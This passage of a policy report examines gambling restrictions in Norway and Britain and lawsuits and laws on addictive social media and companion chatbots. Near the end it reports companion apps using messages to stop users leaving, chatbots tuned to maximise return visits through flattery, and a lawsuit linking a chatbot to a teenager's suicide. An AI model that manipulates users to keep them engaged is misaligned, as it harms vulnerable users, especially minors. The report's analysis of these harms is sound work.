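3. From 2009, Norsk Tipping installed new terminals called Multix, about a fifth as many as before. Players needed a personal card, which allowed a central system to stop anyone who reached the maximum loss. They could also set lower limits or exclude themselves. The new terminals were slower and imposed breaks.

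Engebø and colleagues used phone surveys of 28,251 people aged 15 or older to estimate how many had taken part in each kind of gambling in the past year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
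| Online slots, casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The share of people who played slot machines fell by 17 percentage points after the ban, while the shares who gambled in bingo halls and on foreign websites each rose by only 0.6 points. But most slot players already played other games, such as the lottery, so they could have spent more on those without taking up anything new.

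The revenue figures suggest that some slot players switched to other gambling. Total gambling revenue fell by about a third, from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines brought in 45% of the 2005 total, or about 5.3 billion, so revenue from everything else rose from 6.4 billion to at most 7.9 billion. Even if former slot players accounted for the whole increase, it replaced only a little over a quarter of the lost slot revenue. The share would be higher if the totals leave out foreign websites.

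### Gambling problems after the ban

Calls to the national helpline and the rate of gambling problems both fell. The table shows the share of people who scored 3 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a range that includes both moderate-risk and problem gambling.

| Year | Score of 3 or more | Helpline contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.5% | 2,100 |
| 2007 | 4.3% | – |
| 2008 | 3.6% | 657 |
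| 2010 | 4.4% | – |
| 2013 | 3.0% | – |
| 2015 | 3.2% | 680 |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 764 |

Helpline calls fell by 69% between 2005 and 2008, about twice as much as revenue did. That would make sense if slot machines had caused more than their share of the problems. But calls also depend on publicity. The severity surveys did not all use the same methods, so small differences between years mean little.

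The banknote ban seems to have helped by itself. The Nordic Welfare Centre, an institution of the Nordic governments, reports that fewer people sought help after the ban took effect in 2006, especially among those whose main problem was slot machines. School surveys of teenagers found less gambling and fewer signs of problem gambling in 2006 than in 2005. The same surveys had found no significant change between 2004 and 2005, so a long-running decline is a less likely explanation.

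Studies that tracked individual adults over time had different results. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) surveyed 1,293 former slot players twice in 2007. The players gambled less often and had fewer problems after the slot machine ban. But SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found no significant change in problem gambling between 2007 and 2009. Its comparison began after the banknote ban, so it missed any earlier improvement. Gambling problems are also uncommon enough that a follow-up survey can easily miss a moderate change. SINTEF's result still gives reason to doubt that removing the machines cured most people who already had a serious problem.

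Some of those people moved to other games or already played them. Before the ban, most Norwegians who sought treatment played slot machines, according to Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems*. Afterward only a third did, and sports betting and online games became more common. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013), a study of 99 patients at one clinic, found that patients who arrived after the ban had more severe problems than those who arrived before it.

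These changes could occur even if nobody switched games. Suppose 60 slot players and 40 other gamblers seek treatment each year, and the ban reduces the slot players to 20. The share of patients who play slots then falls from 60 percent to a third, although the number of other gamblers has not changed. If the people who no longer need help had milder problems than the rest, the average severity among patients will also rise.

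The Norwegian surveys had no control group. Gambling participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark over roughly the same period, though it rose in Finland. Engebø and colleagues point out that Sweden's decline was more gradual, while Norway's was steepest from 2005 to 2007, when the restrictions took effect. The surveys also had a low response rate, about 10% overall in 2010.

*Using the Synthetic Control Method* reviews research on South Dakota's three-month ban on gambling machines. Inquiries about treatment fell quickly, then rose again when the machines came back, though not to their earlier level. A general decline in gambling would not explain the rise. By contrast, when South Australia removed 2,168 machines but left many others in place, only 7.5% of 400 people surveyed changed their gambling. Removing some machines may do little if players can easily find others.

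This evidence suggests that slot machines added to Norway's gambling problems, but the improvement did not fully last. By 2019 the share scoring 3 or more had risen to 4.5%, and nearly half of Norwegian gamblers had gambled on a phone. Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* describes a later study in which the group with the most severe problems shrank by half after Norway banned foreign companies' gambling ads in 2021.

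### The £2 limit in betting shops

Britain's fixed-odds betting terminals are touch-screen machines in betting shops, best known for roulette. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on them from £100 to £2. Players could bet once every 20 seconds, and the machines kept an average of 2.7% of roulette stakes. Someone who bet the maximum on roulette without a break would have lost an average of £486 an hour before the cut and less than £10 after it. The limit did not affect players who already bet £2 or less.

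The terminals also offered slot games, which already had a £2 limit but allowed a spin every 2.5 seconds. With a 90% return, nonstop play at that limit costs £288 an hour on average. A roulette player who switched to slots after the cut could therefore have saved much less than one who stayed with roulette.

The pandemic closed betting shops in March 2020, leaving little time to measure the effect on harm. *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023), by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, explains that England's national health survey can't be used to tell whether problem gambling fell, because the survey's method changed between 2018 and 2021. In early 2026, the average session on a betting-shop machine still cost the player £12.48, compared with £3.82 for online slots, according to the commission's *Market overview* (2026).

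### Speed and design rules for online slots

In October 2021, the commission set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin for online slots. It also banned autoplay, which let a game keep spinning without a button press, and features that sped up play or gave an illusion of control. Games could no longer celebrate a payout no larger than the stake, and they had to display the time played and the total won or lost.

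The commission's 2023 assessment compared the six months before these rules with the six months after, using data from a sample of large gambling companies.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slots sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins with a stake over £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Online accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

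These totals imply that the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. The commission was right to conclude that play had become less intense. But people played more sessions, so total spins rose by 2.5%, and the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%. Revenue from slots also kept growing.

The commission also ran surveys of about 300 online slots players each. Its closest question to compulsive use was whether players spent more time than they intended. Before the rules, 42% said they did, compared with 37% five months after, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Both times, 33% reported a recent gambling binge. Among people who had played in the past four weeks, the share who at least sometimes spent more than they could afford fell significantly, from 56% to 48%.

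The survey could have missed a real improvement, because it included anyone who had played in the past 12 months, and some may have described play from before the rules took effect. Many companies had also made similar changes voluntarily before October 2021, which would make the rules look less effective than they were. Other companies introduced their own stake limits, which would make the rules look more effective. Without a control group, the commission could not separate these influences. It also said it could not reliably measure any effect on problem gambling.

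### Stake caps for online slots

Until 2025, British law set no maximum stake for online slots. A £5 limit for all adults began on April 9, 2025, and a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed on May 21. The table shows how online slots had changed by the first quarter of 2026.

| Measure | January–March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
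| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Revenue per session | £3.82 | −5% |

Long sessions and revenue per session both fell, but part of this improvement may not be real because some companies had changed how they measure sessions. Comparisons based on spins and accounts avoid this problem and are less favorable. Revenue per spin rose by about 5%, and the average monthly loss per active account rose from about £51 to £54. Inflation accounts for some of that increase.

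The caps probably had little effect on the average because few people had been betting above them. In the months after the 2021 rules, only 3.3% of spins were above £2. The average could also rise while a small number of heavy bettors lost much less. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* defines success as lower losses per session among people at risk of harm, and fewer people seeking treatment who name online slots as their main problem. The commission's market figures can't be used to check either outcome because they combine all players.

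The National Centre for Social Research is conducting a better evaluation, which combines company data with surveys, interviews and diaries kept by young gamblers. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, says the commission plans to publish the results by the end of 2026. The Redditch Standard's *The UK’s Illegal Gambling Problem Is Real* reports that the tax on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% in April 2026, so researchers will have trouble isolating the effects of the caps in data collected after that.

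Changes in the national gambling survey also make long-term trends hard to follow. The Christian Institute's *Millions in Britain still at risk from gambling* cites an estimate of 1.3 million adult problem gamblers. In December 2026, the commission warned that its current survey may overestimate how many people gamble (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission GSGB*).

### Limits that gamblers set themselves

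Product rules apply to everyone who plays, whereas voluntary limits help only those who use them. In December 2015, the Australian state of Victoria introduced YourPlay, a card that lets people set limits on their machine gambling. In 2019, evaluators found that people used the card for only about 0.01% of the money they bet on machines in pubs and clubs. From 2012, the Canadian province of Nova Scotia required a card to play its machines but left the limits optional. Few players used them, and the province dropped the system in 2014.

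Norway's Multix terminals also require a card, but the loss limit is compulsory. The contrast suggests that a card does little unless it comes with a limit. People may be willing to set limits, since 89% of participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did so for their phones. But the researchers guided those volunteers through setting them, while a gambler in a pub in Victoria had to sign up for a card and remember to use it.

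Pop-up messages reach everyone who plays long enough, but they are easy to dismiss. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths reported in 2014 on an online casino that started showing a message after 1,000 consecutive spins. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but that was still only about 1% of those who saw the message.

Self-exclusion is more forceful because the person can't reverse it until it ends. Britain's GamStop scheme lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling website at once. The charity GamCare promotes it alongside a helpline and software that blocks gambling sites. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) found that more people recognized this combined service but that understanding of it remained weak. People often learn about this help only when they already need it, which limits its value for prevention.

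GamStop can't block illegal sites. *Gambling Commission* (2026), from the news site Gambling.com, reports that searches for sites outside GamStop are one of the main routes to illegal gambling. Some of the people searching have presumably excluded themselves and want to gamble again. A man who blocks himself on Monday and looks for an unblocked site on Friday fits the definition of compulsive use, and GamStop can only partly protect him because it depends on his earlier decision.

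Companies can also intervene without waiting for a customer to ask. Norsk Tipping identified customers with heavy losses and randomly assigned them to receive a phone call, a letter or no contact, with 1,003 people in each group. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that their expected losses over the following year fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. Expected losses are calculated from how much customers bet and the odds of each game. Because the trial had a control group, it is better evidence of an effect on spending than the British before-and-after comparisons. However, the results cover only 596 of the 1,003 people in each group, and people who answer a call from a gambling company may be more open to changing.

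### Illegal sites, moderate players and lost revenue

Gambling companies often argue that restrictions push customers to unlicensed websites, which have no stake limits, checks or self-exclusion. There is some support for this in SBC News (2025), which lists the absence of stake limits among British gamblers' stated reasons for using illegal sites, along with better odds, payment in cryptocurrency and weak identity checks.

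Few people appear to use such sites. The commission estimates that 1% of adults and 4% of online gamblers did so in the past year (Halvorsen, 2026, *UKGC*). This is the first such estimate, so it can't show whether use rose after the stake caps. Web traffic estimates go back further and show no sustained growth over 21 months, according to SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026). One peak came in early 2025, before the caps began. The traffic estimates miss some visitors who hide their location, so they don't rule out a modest shift to such sites.

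Even a small shift could matter, because people who use illegal sites have unusually high rates of gambling problems. In *UKGC Study* (2026), the commission examined bank records that people had agreed to share. Of those who had repeatedly paid illegal sites, 45% scored 8 or more on the severity index. But 91% also gambled with licensed companies, so rules for licensed games still cover part of their gambling. The records can't show whether illegal sites caused the gambling problems or whether people who had already lost control used the sites to get around the limits.

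The burden on moderate players depends heavily on the rule. Britain's stake caps affected few spins, and the speed and design rules did not noticeably spoil the games. The share of players who said they enjoyed online slots was 66% before the 2021 rules and 73% five months after. A few people complained, mostly about losing autoplay, and some said pressing the button for every spin was physically uncomfortable.

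Norway's ban took away a pastime from many people who had no problem with it. Between 20% and 25% of Norwegians played slot machines in 2005, while 5.5% scored 3 or more on the severity index. Even if everyone who scored that high played the machines, at least seven in ten slot players scored below 3. The ban was a loss for them, though perhaps a small one if they had played only a few times a year.

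British companies have not suffered the fall in revenue that some predicted. Online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026). It might have risen more without the caps. The government had expected its full set of gambling reforms to cost the industry about £812 million, but a study by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the University of Glasgow found that the wider economic effects would be limited, according to *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study* (Focus Gaming News).

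Rising revenue is evidence against the industry's objection, but it is also a reason to doubt that the caps greatly reduced harm. If people with gambling problems provide a large share of slot income, a rule that helps many of them should reduce that income. In Norway, by contrast, gambling revenue fell by a third as calls to the country's gambling helpline fell by more than two-thirds.

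## Lawsuits and laws on addictive digital design

British gambling companies need a license, so the regulator can attach conditions such as a minimum time per spin, but companies can run a social media feed or a chatbot without one. In the United States, families and state governments have mostly challenged addictive design by suing companies, while legislators in several countries have begun to write rules specifically for it. Most of these cases and rules concern recommender systems, though California and China now also regulate companion chatbots.

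### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had harmed a young user. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

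Kaley's lawyers could not base their case on the posts and videos she had seen, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for content that other people post. The lawyers argued instead that the design was at fault, and pointed to endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications that prompt people to return. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes the verdict as a shift away from claims about content.

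The court told jurors to ignore the content. Separating content from design is hard, because an endless feed keeps people watching only if they want to see the next video.

The standard of proof on causation helped Kaley. She had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media was the only or main cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube presented data showing that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day. But Shorts launched in 2020, when Kaley was about 14, so the figure can't cover her first eight years on YouTube.

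The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. At least nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The majority found that both companies knew or should have known of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube for 30%. Meta's share equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, which Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports as $201 billion.

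Nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram, so the jury had to weigh her history and the testimony without a comparison group. Experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram found small average benefits, but those averages are weak evidence about a child who was online all day. Because the verdict concerns one person, it is also weak evidence of how many other children the platforms have harmed.

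### Appeals and settlements

In June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Throughout the trial, their lawyers had questioned whether the evidence about design was actually about content, which Section 230 protects. An appeals court could therefore decide whether the distinction between design and content is valid.

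The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the settlement of similar ones. The four companies face more than 3,000 individual complaints, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). None of the next few test cases produced a verdict:

- **R.K.C.**, a minor from Florida, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap in July. He then dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection. Meta said it had paid him nothing, the Daily Journal reports.
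- **Breathitt County**, a Kentucky school district, had the first test case for claims by schools. The companies settled it for $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*.
- **Two more plaintiffs** reached jury selection in Los Angeles on October 28. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* lists endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count the days in a row that two friends exchange messages, among the features they complained of. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap then settled with both plaintiffs, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

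These settlements might mean that the companies fear juries, or only that a trial costs more than a settlement. R.K.C.'s decision to drop his claims against Meta suggests that some plaintiffs have doubts too. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case concerned Meta's failure to protect children from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). It is therefore weak evidence of how juries view addictive feeds.

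### Meta's agreement with the states

State governments won much larger changes than any individual plaintiff did. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled claims by 47 states that it had deliberately addicted children and hidden the danger. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. The table combines settlement terms from the Boston broadcaster GBH (2026) and the Georgia Attorney General's Office (2026).

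| Feature | Requirement for young users |
|---|---|
| Daily use | No more than two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined |
| Continuous use | Mandatory pause after 15 minutes, with further pauses at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and silent from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days |
| Autoplay and personalized feeds | Prompts that offer to turn them off |

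Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block, according to the California Attorney General's Office. This makes the limit much stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could dismiss. But autoplay, one of the features at issue in Kaley's case, gets only a prompt.

Two hours is also a generous limit. Teenagers in TikTok's test averaged about 108 minutes a day before the prompt. If use of Instagram and Facebook is similar, the limit will affect heavy users but not the average teenager. Heavy users may then move to another app, as adults did when researchers paid them to leave Instagram.

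The settlement is meant to address this problem by involving Meta's rivals. Orlando Weekly reports that if TikTok and YouTube also adopt one-hour daily limits, Meta will pay the full amount and tighten its own limits; otherwise, it will pay about 70%. CyberInsider puts the payment at $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Spread over ten years, even the full amount would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. The design changes could cost Meta more if they reduce the time young people spend looking at ads.

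Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block initially last only five. PBS reports that an independent auditor will assess how well the safety features work. This improves on many of the gambling rules, which governments introduced without a good way to measure their effects. However, the daily limit covers only Instagram and Facebook, and Meta's feed of generated video, Vibes, launched in the separate Meta AI app.

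### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design poses to users' mental health. The European Commission, which enforces the law, opened a case against TikTok in February 2024. Two months later it opened another over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok withdrew the rewards program from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

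In February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Platforms can track these signs more easily than questionnaire scores, but someone who works late may scroll at night without losing control.

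The Commission considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents. It suggested turning off infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and changing the recommender. These findings were preliminary, and TikTok could respond before any final decision. A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

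The Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms and lets them choose how to reduce each risk. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could set direct rules on addictive design and manipulative interfaces for a wider range of companies. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

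Neither measure was designed mainly for generative AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills through AI use, finds that most policy proposals against social media addiction do not address AI services. It adds that the EU's AI Act bans intentional subliminal techniques. A chatbot trained to retain users could keep them talking through open flattery, which is not subliminal.

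### American laws on addictive feeds

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. A feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows is still legal. The law also bars notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she issues final ones.

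California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. From January 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps to find out whether a user is a minor, instead of acting only when they already know. Virginia's 2025 law instead limits people under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app by default, and parents can raise or lower the limit. The technology trade group NetChoice sued to block both laws.

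The New York and California definitions cover feeds of media that users generate or share, which may leave a gap. A platform that filled a feed with videos from its own model could argue that the feed was not legally "addictive", however closely it followed a child's interests, because no user had made or shared the videos. A state could close the gap by including media that the platform generates.

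California's law requires platforms to publish how many minors use them and how many have parental consent for the feed. Those numbers can show whether parents use the rule, but not whether children sleep more or find it easier to stop. To measure those effects, a state would need to survey young people before and after the change and compare them with young people elsewhere.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

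California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this rule before the bill passed.

The final law deals mainly with deception and self-harm. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000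 per violation, whichever is greater.

A three-hour reminder will miss a lot of compulsive use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. Someone who opens a companion app 30 times a day for five minutes each time may never see the reminder. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report how many users tried to stop using the app and failed.

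China's rules for humanlike AI services deal with dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final measures in 2026, effective from July. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human relationships a design goal. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to make leaving easy. Emotional companion services had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

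The duty to let people leave would cover the messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, including the effective tactic of hinting at "one more thing". A regulator can test compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading the reply. A ban on addiction as a design goal is harder to enforce, because a company can train a chatbot to increase return visits and say its goal is usefulness. Inspectors would need to see the training data and the metrics the company used to choose between versions.

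### Who is responsible for generated content

Section 230 protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It does not protect people or companies from liability for information they are responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part". YouTube therefore has a strong defense if a person uploads a defamatory video, but it might count as one of the video's creators if its own model wrote and produced it.

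Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in a 2023 hearing, although the court did not rule on the question. Those who disagree argue that a model responds to a user's request and draws on text other people wrote. Courts have protected services that rearrange or summarize other people's information, and have often asked whether the service itself contributed to what made the content unlawful.

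The strength of a platform's defense may depend on how much the user contributed. When a TikTok user uploads a video made with another company's generator, TikTok is still hosting someone else's content. When a person asks a platform's own tool for a birthday greeting and the tool adds a false claim about a neighbor, the user and the platform have both contributed to the content. The defense is weakest when the platform generates a video that nobody requested, or when a companion chatbot generates its own reason for the user to stay.

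Even when Section 230 does not protect a company, the plaintiff must still prove negligence and causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* summarizes legal filings that describe months of intensive use, growing dependence and withdrawal from other people. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

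Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), an opinion article by a researcher on the subject, considers whether the reasoning in Kaley's case could extend to generative AI. According to the article, a key question, as with tobacco, is whether a company knew its product was addictive. Meta has published a paper stating that it developed its AI characters to increase engagement. The paper could help a plaintiff prove what Meta intended, but not that Meta knew the characters were harmful. The article acknowledges that generative AI is not formally recognized as addictive.

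A generator would also make it harder to separate design from content, as the jurors in Los Angeles had to do. A company can switch off autoplay without changing any video, but training a chatbot on return visits changes what the chatbot says. If Section 230 did not cover the chatbot's words, a plaintiff would have less reason to avoid discussing them, but the company could defend them as free speech.

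### Free speech and design

NetChoice argues that laws on addictive feeds violate the First Amendment because choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing. The Supreme Court majority gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by describing curated feeds as expressive, but it left open whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed that shows whatever keeps each person watching, for example, may not express any view.

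In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's SB 976 stand. It held that NetChoice had not shown that the feed rules were unconstitutional in general, since whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, because the requirement restricted particular content and California could have used less restrictive means.

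Defenders of these laws reply that design is not speech, because a ban on autoplay or midnight notifications applies equally to a sermon, a makeup tutorial and a campaign video. This argument is strong for such bans and weaker for a daily time limit, which is neutral about content but still restricts how much lawful speech a person can see. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so a product can be absorbing and interactive and still count as protected speech.

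A ban on chatbots begging users to stay is easier to challenge on free speech grounds than a required break after an hour, because the ban controls what the chatbot can say and the break controls only timing. A ban on using return visits as a training reward would fall between the two, since it would change the chatbot's replies without forbidding any particular message. When Character.AI raised a free speech defense in the Garcia case, the judge declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

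### The "digital heroin" proposal

Platforms' own policies on AI content mostly address problems other than addictive design. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies. Most of these platforms required labels on AI content or removed it if it broke existing rules. Viewers can learn from a label that a video is AI-generated, but not whether the company tuned the AI to keep them watching.

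Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, propose much stronger rules. They presented their position paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Brunelle (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, a blog post by a software developer who attended the talk, adds details about the policies. The argument has six steps:

1. Feeds of short videos are already addictive.
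2. Generators are becoming fast enough to produce new content within seconds of a person's reaction.
3. A system that sees each reaction and adjusts the next item can personalize content more closely than a recommender can.
4. Companies that profit from engagement will use this ability to maximize it, and addiction is a shortcut to that goal.
5. Compulsive use will therefore reach unprecedented levels and damage mental health, cognitive development and social stability, with adolescents at particular risk.
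6. Governments should therefore control these systems much as they control addictive substances, particularly for minors.

There is good evidence that some people use feeds compulsively, although average effects on mood are small. Genie 3 shows that fast generation is realistic, but cost is still an obstacle to a free video feed. Companies have shown they are willing to optimize for engagement in advertising and chatbots.

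Much less evidence supports the claim that closer personalization will greatly increase compulsive use. Kuaishou's personalized video ads raised revenue only slightly. Optimizing for engagement also does not always favor the most compulsive product. Chai got more users to return by avoiding replies that people rejected than by prolonging conversations. The central harm is a forecast, and researchers have not yet compared compulsive use of feeds generated in real time with that of ordinary feeds.

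The comparison with heroin is also unproven. Heroin causes physical dependence and can kill by overdose, and no study has shown anything similar for generated media. Khraishi and colleagues cite research on dopamine and social media, but a dopamine response alone does not make something a drug. The comparison could make regulation harder, because a company can easily show that its video app is less dangerous than heroin without showing that it is safe.

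Under the proposed policies, services whose primary function is to maximize engagement would be labeled "Designated Addictive Systems". Before launch, a company would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it had reduced the risks. Regular public audits would follow. Brunelle's notes list possible safeguards, such as turning off autoplay and infinite scroll, enforced breaks, limited access for children, bans on manipulative interfaces and fines linked to revenue. Despite the label, these measures resemble Britain's rules for online slots far more than drug prohibition, and the case for them does not depend on the claim about heroin.

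Defining a service's "primary function" would be difficult. OpenAI said Sora was for creativity, and any chatbot company can say its product is for conversation. A regulator could instead ask whether a company uses clicks, watch time or return visits to train a generator or choose between versions, and could check the answer in company records. But this test would also cover a language-learning app that checks whether its students come back, so the regulator would still need to decide which uses were harmful.

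A safety case based on a short test before launch could easily miss effects that build over weeks, as the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots suggests. Meta released a new version of its AI characters every few weeks during part of their development, so requiring a month-long trial for every version would slow harmless fixes as well as risky changes. But exempting small updates would let a company gradually change a chatbot's personality without a trial.

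### Auditing effects over time

Safety tests usually check one reply at a time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that such tests can't establish whether a chatbot is safe to use for months. It describes a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply might be kind and reasonable, but together they might make it harder for the person to consider another explanation. Longer transcripts would help an auditor see the pattern but wouldn't show whether the person had stopped calling friends.

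The paper proposes that an audit name a specific harm in advance and then test whether use of the system contributes to it. The audit needs a specific harm because not every change in users is harmful. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every day may become more confident. The audit would also need to examine vulnerable groups separately. The auditor should choose these groups before seeing the results, because comparing enough groups will turn up some differences by chance.

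The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that platforms cite inconclusive research in court while withholding the data that could settle the question. It wants laws on AI to give independent researchers access to company data from the start. It also warns that governments will act too late if they wait for average harm to rise. The case for access is strong, but researchers would find small average effects whether a few people were badly hurt or hardly anyone was, so such effects are not evidence of hidden harm.

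CyberInsider reports that, under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent foundation will study teenagers' well-being using data from people who agree to share it. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and teenagers who hide their use from their parents seem unlikely to volunteer. Requiring companies to give researchers access to user data would reduce this bias, but it would raise a serious privacy problem for companion chatbots, whose records contain intimate conversations. Researchers could avoid reading most of these conversations by linking only each person's chatbot version and hours of use to a survey that the person agreed to answer.
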